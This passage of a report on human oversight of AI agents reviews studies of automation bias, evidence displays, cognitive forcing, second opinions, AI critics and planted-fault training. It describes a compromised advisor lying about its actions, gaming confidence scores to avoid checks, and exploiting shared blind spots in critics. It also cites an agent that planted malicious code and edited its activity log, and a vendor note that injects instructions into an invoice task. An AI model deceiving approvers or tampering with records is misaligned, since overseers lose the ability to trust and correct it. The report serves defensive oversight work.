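Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people with the Ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People with the Ledger decided about five seconds faster, which suggests that it saved them some of the effort of piecing together the history. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where people approved seven of 30 requests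 with either display.

People with the Ledger also refused more legitimate requests than people with the conventional prompt, so greater suspicion explains part of the difference between the groups. If the conventional-prompt group had refused 14.2% of legitimate requests, as the Ledger group did, but had been no better at telling legitimate requests from unsafe ones, it would have caught about 57% of the unsafe requests. The Ledger group caught 76%, so most of the improvement seems to come from better judgement.

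In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe, the Ledger group's rates would mean stopping 76 unsafe requests instead of 45, but also about 1,400 legitimate ones instead of about 820.

The volunteers saw only correct statements about consequences. In real use, the program would have to work out the consequences, and it can fail. In a separate test on 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence for the other six. With part of the record missing, it detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the record was complete. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could cause automation bias, and they call for a study of whether reviewers would catch such a mistake.

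The program can also block actions without asking anybody. When it blocked everything that it flagged or could not assess, one agent carried out an unsafe action in six of 120 runs, down from 52, and still completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the program handle clear violations and sending people the requests for which it lacks evidence, with a note of what is missing. Approvers would then see many fewer prompts, but mainly the cases that are hardest to judge.

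### Who controls the evidence

A compromised AI advisor writes its own explanations, chooses its sources and may set its confidence score. Danry and colleagues found that a wrong verdict is more convincing when it comes with a false explanation, so better explanations can make a compromised advisor more dangerous.

One way to judge a display is to ask what would change on it if the advisor lied. Suppose the agent in the invoice case falsely reported that report.csv contained only summary totals. A checklist based on that report would show that the agent had respected the user's restriction. The Ledger would still show that the file came from the raw rows, because the Ledger does not use the agent's report.

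An approver can safely accept some evidence even from a dishonest advisor, because it can be checked without trusting anyone. In a maze, no valid path leads to a wrong exit, so an advisor that had to draw a path to a wrong exit would have to cross a wall. However, the advisor could cross where it was hard to see, and it would be unlikely to turn its own line blue to mark the crossing. A program that the advisor does not control would have to provide that warning.

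Independent evidence is of limited use if the approver can't easily act on it. The biased models had no control over their heatmaps, which exposed the bias, but the clinicians regained little of their lost accuracy. A record is also independent only while the advisor can't change it. During the AI Security Institute's exercises, the agent that tried to plant malicious code also edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Hossain and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot alter the recorder or the user's restriction, and an organisation that relied on such a display would have to ensure that neither could be altered.

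Even a perfect record of an agent's actions would not reveal every kind of fault. It could show that an agent compared two suppliers and recommended the more expensive one, but not whether that supplier was worth the money. It also could not show whether a patient has pneumonia. Independent evidence for recommendations like these has to come from another person or system that examines the same case.

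## Disagreement prompts and second opinions

If an approver can't verify a recommendation directly, it helps to have another judgement to compare it with. The easiest one to obtain is the approver's own, as long as the approver forms it before the recommendation can influence it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* is any design that makes people think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

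In one forcing design, people answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI help. The table shows how well people picked out the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
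|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, with no significant difference among the three designs. But when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who saw no suggestion. Forcing also left accuracy across all questions almost unchanged, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%.

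People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance. Many approvals are routine work, and Riva, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, thinks people doing routine work usually abandon systems that demand effort. Riva expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate the extra effort.

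Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by how much they enjoyed effortful thinking (*need for cognition*). When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed thinking more, and from 3% to 6% in the other half, where the rise could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think. However, both halves improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoyed thinking more and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The people who enjoyed thinking more were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than immediate explanations.

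Later experiments have had mixed results. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. People looked for the shortest path through a network in one study and corrected spelling and grammar in another. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, probably because they make answers to tasks like these easier to check.

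*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused when 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The designs did especially badly among people who enjoy thinking less than others do.

The experiment closest to approving an agent's plan is by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They asked 214 people to review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

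People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who did the what-if exercise, so the paper recommends identifying assumptions. But neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. The paper's adjusted analysis also contradicts its raw results in two ways. It ranks the assumptions group last for accuracy instead of first, and it shows people doing better on the tasks with errors instead of worse. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had accidentally counted correct answers as wrong. Identifying assumptions would then have a significant advantage over no exercise, but the paper doesn't establish whether this mistake occurred.

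A language model wrote the assumptions that people chose from. A compromised advisor writing them could leave out the one that mattered, such as the assumption that the auditor may see the raw invoice rows. It would be safer to ask the user what the auditor's file should contain before showing the agent's request. The user would probably remember asking for totals only, but would still have to open the file to find the raw rows.

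Few users would answer such a question dozens of times a day. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, judged partly by the AI system's uncertainty. That might work for accidental errors, but a compromised advisor could avoid triggering the question by reporting high confidence. It is also unclear how long the benefits would last. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing in single sessions. After a few days, users may start clicking through the question without thinking.

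### Asking for a second opinion

An approver who knows too little to form a judgement could use someone else's judgement. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in three online experiments in *Does More Advice Help?*. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another person's verdict on every review. The researchers had collected these verdicts earlier from people who had not seen the AI's advice.

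Second opinions reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance. When the second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI, participants followed the AI's wrong advice about 12 percentage points less often and rejected its right advice about six points more often. Accuracy did not change significantly.

At those rates, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a third of the time. If 100 of 10,000 recommendations were faulty, second opinions would lead approvers to catch about 12 more of the faulty ones and reject about 600 more of the sound ones. An organisation might accept 50 needless rejections for each extra catch where a fault could be disastrous, but not in ordinary work.

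Participants reacted to disagreement without much regard for how informative it was. How often each group of advisers agreed with the AI shows how good their opinions were. Before any second opinion, the AI had a 25% chance of being wrong about a review.

| Source of second opinions | Share correct | Chance the AI was wrong if they agreed with it | Chance the AI was wrong if they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
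| People who usually agreed with the AI | 72% | 20% | 43% |
| People who usually disagreed with the AI | 42% | 22% | 26% |

Disagreement from the first group was a good reason to recheck the AI's recommendation. The second group did worse than a coin toss, so its disagreement gave participants little reason to recheck. Yet over-reliance fell more among participants who saw the second group's opinions, simply because they saw more disagreement. When the second opinion agreed with the AI, participants relied on the AI no more than people who had no second opinion.

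One reason may be that few people read the reviews. Each was nearly 300 words long, but half the participants finished the whole experiment in less than three minutes. At that speed they could do little more than compare the two verdicts. Someone who read the reviews might benefit more from a disagreement. Lu and colleagues suspect that people used disagreement as a shortcut for judging the AI instead of thinking harder about each review.

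A second experiment, with 516 people, found that it made little difference whether second opinions were labeled as coming from a person or another AI model. The opinions themselves were the same, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw none.

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for it, and most of these never asked. Among those whose second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI, 31 asked at least once. These 31 followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% among similar people without that option, and did not reject right advice significantly more often. But they had chosen to ask, so they may have been more careful to begin with. They also asked nearly as often when the AI was right (47%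 of reviews) as when it was wrong (51%), so they were not good at telling when they needed help. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong with report.csv has no reason to ask for a second opinion on it.

An organisation can also appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose role is to object. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to a language model in experiments on groups making decisions with AI advice. When the model argued against the AI's recommendation, the groups showed signs of relying on the AI more appropriately. A devil's advocate may supply a useful argument, but because it always objects, the objection itself is not evidence of a fault. Approvers still have to tell whether the argument is sound or only plausible, which is difficult.

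### AI critics and debates

Unlike a devil's advocate, an AI critic should object only when it finds a problem. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so their main contribution was to filter out false alarms.

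In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This should work if flaws in a false argument are easier to point out than to hide. Michael and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with human debaters, who argued over questions about a story that the judges could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and found that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor any arguments.

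These results are impressive, but an approver's advisor is usually right far more than half the time and has already given its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested ways to help people in that position. They told participants that an AI model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered about 75% of the questions correctly. The questions covered medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language that few people speak.

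In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to the model. Half first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers, as in a debate with one speech on each side. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time.

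When the model's own answer was wrong, however, people who had read the arguments for both sides were significantly more accurate than people who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but its result is the most encouraging one for anyone worried about a compromised advisor. They found no sign that the arguments made people less accurate when the model was right.

Recchia and colleagues also looked at the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so the person had little to catch. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. A model that was deliberately misleading people might avoid contradicting itself.

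The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also had a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%.

Researching a question made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms several of them may come to trust the conclusion without checking the step where the reasoning fails. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among people who could earn an extra $15 for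 each correct answer.

Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied widely. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI help, while two others got 50% and 58%. With so few people, these extremes may not mean much. But the scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers clustered around its own score of 75%, as one would expect if they mostly followed it. If so, a second person who had seen the same answers would have caught few additional mistakes.

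Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges using any such method did better than judges who simply consulted a leading modern model that chose which answer to defend. Their own experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. A newer critic might well find more mistakes, but those made by newer advisors may also be harder to find.

### Adding a second person

European law will normally require two people to confirm a face-recognition match before anyone acts on it. Experiments with cockpit automation give reason to doubt that the second person will notice what the first one missed, as the rule assumes. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews of students were just as likely as students working alone to miss events that the automated aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. A year later, Mosier and colleagues found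 that the bias also persisted in professional aircrews.

When two people at the same controls see an announcement at the same time, each may assume that the other is checking it. That assumption can be reasonable. In the earlier example of the $50,000 payments, a $10 check prevented an average loss of $40. If a colleague independently catches 80% of the wrong payments, the clerk's own check prevents an average loss of only $8, so it no longer seems worth doing. If the colleague reasons the same way, neither of them will check the payments.

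Even a partial loss of effort can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Two people who would each catch 80% of faults alone might catch only 50% each when each knows the other is also checking. Together they would catch 75%, slightly fewer than one person working alone.

In breast screening, where the conditions are different, a second person can help. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a further reader or a discussion settles any disagreement. Taylor and Potts found in a 2008 review that this arrangement detected more cancers than a single reading and recalled fewer healthy women for further tests. Each radiologist has to give a verdict on the images, often without knowing the other's, whereas a member of an aircrew can say nothing and leave the matter to a colleague.

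In the mammography experiment by Evans and colleagues, all six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, which suggests that a second reader would have had a good chance of finding those seven. But a second reader in the clinic would also rarely see cancer, and might miss some of the same cases for that reason.

### When checkers miss the same faults

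Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they always miss the same faults, both miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each checker and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical.

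| Correlation between misses | Faults that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

A moderate correlation of 0.5 between misses triples the number of faults that get through, compared with independent misses. Independence isn't enough by itself, though. In the Anthropic experiment with dangerous commands, the testers' misses were close to independent of the classifier's, but the testers caught so little that they hardly improved on the classifier alone.

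A critic built on the same model as the advisor will probably make many of the same mistakes. If the advisor misreads a clause in a contract, a second copy may well misread it too. This could help explain why experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions for checking its own answers would help a non-expert find the right answer. A critic from another company may have different weaknesses, but if both models learned from much the same text, they will share some mistakes.

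If corrupted training compromised the advisor, a critic built on the same model may have the same hidden flaw. The two could then miss almost all the same errors when those errors serve the corrupted aim, even if their misses on ordinary errors are close to independent. Testing the pair on ordinary errors would give the operator a false sense of security.

Two quite different models can also fail together if they read the same corrupted material. In the invoice case, a critic that read the whole record of the agent's work would also read the vendor's note, and might accept it as permission to send the raw rows. A critic given only the user's instruction and the file would not see the planted text unless the agent had copied it into the file. Its task would also be easier, because it would only have to compare "summary totals only" with a page of individual invoices.

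A human second reviewer needs similar protection. A reviewer who receives the agent's summary and a note that a colleague has approved the request starts with the same misleading account as the first reviewer and a further reason to accept it. It would be better for the second reviewer to start with the original instruction and the file, and to give a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's.

Even if two checkers together miss only 4% of faults, an attacker who knew which faults they both miss could get past them every time. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of cognitive forcing against manipulation by an AI system over a longer conversation. Most experiments with second opinions also used ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how well a second opinion works against someone who is trying to get past it.

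### When most objections are wrong

A second checker also wrongly rejects some sound recommendations. Suppose that each of two independent checkers misses 20% of faults and wrongly rejects 5% of sound recommendations. The results depend on what happens when they disagree. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 recommendations, 100 of which are faulty.

| Rule | Faults caught | Sound recommendations rejected |
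|---|---|---|
| One checker | 80 | 495 |
| Two checkers, either can reject | 96 | 965 |
| Two checkers, both must reject | 64 | 25 |

Letting either checker reject a recommendation catches 16 more faults but causes 470 more needless rejections. Requiring both to reject removes nearly all the needless rejections but lets through 36 faults instead of 20. Sending disagreements to a third person, as in breast screening, can do better than either rule if that person has the time and skill to settle them.

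When the critic is an AI, the approver usually settles the disagreement. If the critic performs as well as one of these checkers, it raises 575 objections, of which only 80 (14%) are right. An approver who investigates them and usually finds nothing wrong may start to dismiss them unread. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people give to language models in decisions, cites evidence that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

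A critic can do as much harm when it raises no objection as when it raises a false alarm. The chance of a fault falls from 1% to about 0.2% when the critic doesn't object, so the approver has good reason to check only flagged recommendations. Suppose the approver would catch 70 of the 100 faults by checking everything. If they check only the flagged recommendations, which contain 80 of the faults, and recognise 70% of those, they catch 56. Adding the critic has then lowered the catch rate, although it has also saved the approver more than 9,400 checks.

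Approvers may not trust a critic more for being right, either. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant corrected a human adviser's mistakes in planning a student's courses. The 157 participants trusted the adviser less after seeing a mistake, but did not trust the assistant more for correcting it. They were receiving advice rather than approving it, so an approver who works with a critic every day might respond differently.

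A critic that objects less often can therefore protect more. Suppose a more selective critic catches only 60 of the 100 faults but wrongly objects to 50 sound recommendations instead of 495, so more than half its objections are right. If the approver investigates all of this critic's objections but only half of the other's, the selective critic brings 60 faults to the approver's attention and the other brings 40.

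## Warnings, training and planted errors

Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with a system's reliability. For example, an approver with calibrated trust might investigate every objection from a reliable critic but only half of those from an unreliable one. Many warnings and training courses aim to calibrate trust, but an approver can know exactly how often an advisor is wrong and still miss every error.

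Suppose an AI system proposes 900 supplier payments and 100 customer refunds. The payments are all correct, but an attacker has corrupted half of the refunds. The approver correctly believes that 5% of the proposals are wrong. A wrong proposal costs the company $200, and a check costs $10 and finds 80% of faults. Each check therefore seems to save an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8, less than it costs, so the approver checks nothing and the company loses $10,000. Checking only the refunds would have cost $1,000 and saved $8,000.

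Knowing the error rate for refunds would have solved the problem here, but the attacker could then corrupt only refunds to new customers, or only those that arrive on a Friday. The approver would again be relying on an average over the wrong group.

### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings with a simulated AI system whose errors were all of one kind. People looked at invented tissue samples and judged whether each showed a disease by whether it had more dark or light cells. The system suggested an answer for 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with the same mix of colours. The task was easy, and people working alone in earlier studies had made very few mistakes.

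In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people answered wrongly on the ten samples where the AI was wrong.

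| Experiment and message | With the message | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1: 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 30% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 35% |

Vicente and Matute recommend telling people the error rate instead of the accuracy. That may be good advice, but the first experiment found no significant difference between the two messages. The only significant difference was between people who were told the 20% error rate and people who were given no message, and it appeared only in the second half of the samples with AI help.

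The third experiment repeated the second almost exactly, yet the warning had no significant effect while the AI was giving advice. Averaged across the two experiments, weighted by number of participants, error rates were about 24% with the warning and 32% without. That benefit, if real, would be worth having, since a warning takes almost no effort to add. But in the third experiment, people with AI help made eight times as many mistakes, even with a warning, as people without AI help, who got only 4% of the same samples wrong.

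People followed the AI's wrong recommendations even though they had a fair idea of how often it was wrong, so poor calibration does not explain these mistakes. In the third experiment, people who noticed errors estimated afterwards that about 20% of the AI's recommendations had been wrong, whether or not they had read the warning. The true figure was 16.7%. In the first experiment, the people who had read nothing about accuracy gave the best estimate, 22%, but made the most mistakes.

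The messages in the first experiment did not make people perform noticeably worse when the AI was right. But Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less when warned that it might be biased. A warning that appears on every AI system, sound or corrupted, can make approvers more suspicious in general but doesn't show them which recommendation to suspect. The alerts in *Are You Sure?* did point to suspicious output, but people still missed most of the attacks.

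### Meeting failures in training

People seem to learn more from seeing a system fail than from hearing that it might. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with a similar life-support simulation. The researchers told all 23 participants, who were engineering students, that the automated aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half of the students, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults during training.

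The aid then failed in two different ways during the main session. When it first failed to raise an alarm, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures missed the problem, compared with 18% of those who had met such failures in training. The second time, the rates were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one missed alarm what the others had learned in training.

At the end, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. Seventy-four percent of the students followed the diagnosis, and those who had experienced missed alarms in training did no better than the others. Their training had taught them to look for problems the aid didn't report, but not to doubt the diagnoses it gave.

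In a companion experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed students to wrong diagnoses during training instead. These students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was showing, and the training did not eliminate wrong decisions. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation* that between 20% and 75% of participants in the group's earlier experiments followed a wrong diagnosis.

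Bahner and colleagues infer that training should include failures of all of a system's main functions. That is feasible for an aid that raises alarms and diagnoses faults, but an AI agent that writes code, sends files and makes purchases can fail in many more ways. An attacker can look for a failure that the training left out.

It is also unclear how long the extra caution lasts. Reichenbach and colleagues report that, among students in the 88-person experiment who saw an early failure, none of 22 accepted a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and two of 22 did after 20 correct ones. The difference could easily be due to chance. There were signs that one correct task could undo the caution among the programmers who supervised a coding agent.

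### Teaching people about AI

General courses on AI are even less specific than practice with failures. Flawed ChatGPT suggestions misled 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour AI course, although the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with.

Teaching people about the specific model they will use seems more promising. In a 2022 experiment, Chiang and Yin gave people short tutorials before they made decisions with a model's help. An interactive tutorial about that model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task, but made no difference to people who were not, perhaps because they could not work out the right answer themselves.

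Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people where a model fails. Their method finds groups of similar cases on which people are likely to trust the model too much or too little, and describes each group in words. People practise on examples before they start work. This training, called *onboarding*, raised accuracy by about 5% when people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. It helped less when they answered questions with a language model.

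Onboarding addresses the problem with averages, since it could teach the approver in the earlier example to check refunds. But it can only cover weaknesses that somebody has already found. If an attacker started corrupting refunds after the course, an approver who had been taught that the system was reliable on refunds might be less likely to check them than one who had no training.

### Phishing as a test of training against deception

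The largest body of evidence on training people to resist deliberate deception comes from phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick the recipient into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, more than 19,500 employees received one fake phishing email a month. Four groups each saw a different kind of lesson after clicking, while a control group saw only an error page. On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees than in the control group.

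The subject of the email mattered far more than the training, as these four examples show. The last column averages the four trained groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group that clicked | Trained employees who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training cut clicks by about two-thirds for the login email, which hardly anyone fell for anyway, but made almost no difference for the vacation email. An attacker who switched from the login email to the vacation email would gain far more clicks than the training prevented. Sending more emails also helps the attacker. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. Hundreds of them had avoided seven emails before clicking on the eighth.

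The effect was small partly because few people paid attention to the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who saw one but did not finish it. People who finish lessons may already be more careful, although Ho and colleagues found no such benefit among those who completed a non-interactive lesson. Each additional non-interactive lesson an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. This probably reflects differences among employees as well as the lessons themselves, because only people who keep clicking can complete several.

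The hospital also required a yearly security course. Employees who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it many months before. This comparison would not detect a benefit that lasted all year, but it gives no reason to think a yearly course on automation bias would protect approvers.

Other studies have produced both better and worse results. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues with 14,000 employees, in which trained staff failed more often than untrained staff. Lain and colleagues later ran a smaller study in which training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for further failures. The benefit may therefore have come from the reminder rather than what the training taught.

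*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result from more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies. Employees who failed a test and then finished a follow-up course were on average 70% less likely to do something unsafe in later tests. It is hard to say how much of this the training caused, because most people who fail one test would pass the next without any training, especially if the next email is less convincing. The hospital study had a control group to rule out this kind of explanation.

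The content of the training may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 university students and staff. Training people to stop and think about the request in an email worked better than teaching them more rules for recognising phishing. This habit depends less on knowing particular tricks, so it might transfer better to new kinds of fault.

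Approvers should have some advantages over people reading email, because they know they are supposed to make a decision and their employer can insist that they finish the training. But they have more reason to trust an agent they have given a job than an email from a stranger. The request to send report.csv would pass most of the tests that phishing courses teach, since it came from the user's own agent and named the right recipient.

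### Planting faults among real work

Airports train and test baggage screeners on the job with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or another forbidden item into the X-ray image of a real bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that screeners see a message when they find a planted image, when they miss one, and when they raise an alarm although the software planted nothing. The last message does not mean that the alarm was wrong, because the bag may contain a real weapon.

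Planted images make threats less rare, which should counter the tendency to miss rare targets. They also give screeners feedback on their misses, which screeners would otherwise seldom get. Regular feedback generally improves motivation at work, so researchers expect planted images to motivate screeners too.

Signal detection theory gives an estimate of how much planted faults might help an approver. Take the approver described earlier, with a d′ of 2, who treats a missed fault and a needless rejection as equally bad. If 100 of 10,000 recommendations are faulty, this approver does best by rejecting so few that they catch only about ten of the faults. If the company adds 1,000 planted faults, about 10% of all recommendations are faulty. An approver who can't tell planted faults from real ones, and cares equally about both, should then catch about 46 of the 100 real faults. However, they would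 also have 1,000 more recommendations to review and would make about 180 needless rejections instead of about five.

Planted faults make approvers stricter only if the approvers care about catching them. Missing one does the company no harm, so an approver who thought only about real losses would have no reason to become stricter. The reason has to come from feedback, pride or a consequence at work.

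Results from covert tests, in which investigators try to carry mock weapons through security, are less reassuring. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, although American airports had used planted images for years. The tests covered whole checkpoints, including body searches, so they do not show how well screeners read X-ray images. However, an organisation should not judge its security by planted images alone, because screeners may be good at spotting those images while the checkpoint still fails to stop someone who is trying to get past it.

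Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents in the same way. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that this can be done safely. In a workplace, a separate program would have to block any planted action that an approver accepted, then tell the approver what they had missed.

Making the faults realistic would be harder. A picture of a knife only has to look right in one X-ray image, but a planted version of the report.csv request would need a file of raw rows, a record of how the agent made the file, and a user instruction not to send it. If any of these looked odd, approvers could learn to spot the oddity instead of the fault. They would then catch most planted faults but no more real attacks than before.

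Even realistic planted faults might teach approvers to catch only the kinds that the organisation plants, as the life-support experiments suggest. The organisation could keep some kinds of fault out of training and use them only in occasional tests without feedback. If approvers caught 90% of the familiar kinds and 30% of the others, the organisation would know that the training had not generalised. It could also ask people who did not design the training to invent new faults, and reward them for faults that approvers miss. The advisor should not have access to the list of planted faults, because a compromised advisor could use it to choose faults that approvers were not practising on.

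Measuring catch rates this way takes many tests. If an approver catches 27 of 30 planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Spreading thirty tests over ten kinds of fault leaves three of each, far too few to identify a kind that the approver always misses. Pooling results from a whole team gives better estimates, and the team's catch rate usually matters more than one person's when deciding whether the safeguard works.

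Mitchell and colleagues suggest that someone who misses a fault could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff, and that people may start to work for the measure instead of its purpose. An approver whose pay depends on catching planted faults has a strong incentive to learn what they look like. An approver who rejected everything would also get a perfect score, so the organisation would have to count needless rejections of real recommendations too.

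### Holding approvers accountable

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether people make fewer errors with an automated aid when they expect to have to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Students accountable for a different part of the work, such as how well they followed a moving target, did not see the same benefit.

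An employer can easily hold approvers accountable for the wrong thing. Judging them by how many requests they clear in an hour gives them a reason to check less. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and separating the people who approve an AI system's work from those who benefit when it is approved.

Accountability may not work as well on professionals. In the 1998 cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious in general.

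Accountability can also make approvers reject too much. Someone who will be blamed for a bad payment but not for a late one has good reason to refuse anything unfamiliar. The threat of blame also will not help approvers find more faults if they lack the time or information to find them.

### Losing the ability to check

Warnings, training and accountability all depend on an approver being able to recognise a fault when they decide to check. Bainbridge argued that automation erodes this ability, because people who seldom do a task themselves get worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and add that people who learn a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skills they need to supervise the agent.

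The best-known evidence from medicine is Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. The researchers compared examinations done without the system in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The doctors were experienced, so a lack of basic training alone can't explain the drop.

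The study can't establish that the AI system caused the drop. It compared two periods instead of randomly assigning some doctors to work with AI, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. With 1,443 examinations, the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive whenever the system was off, which a reminder might fix more easily than a loss of skill.

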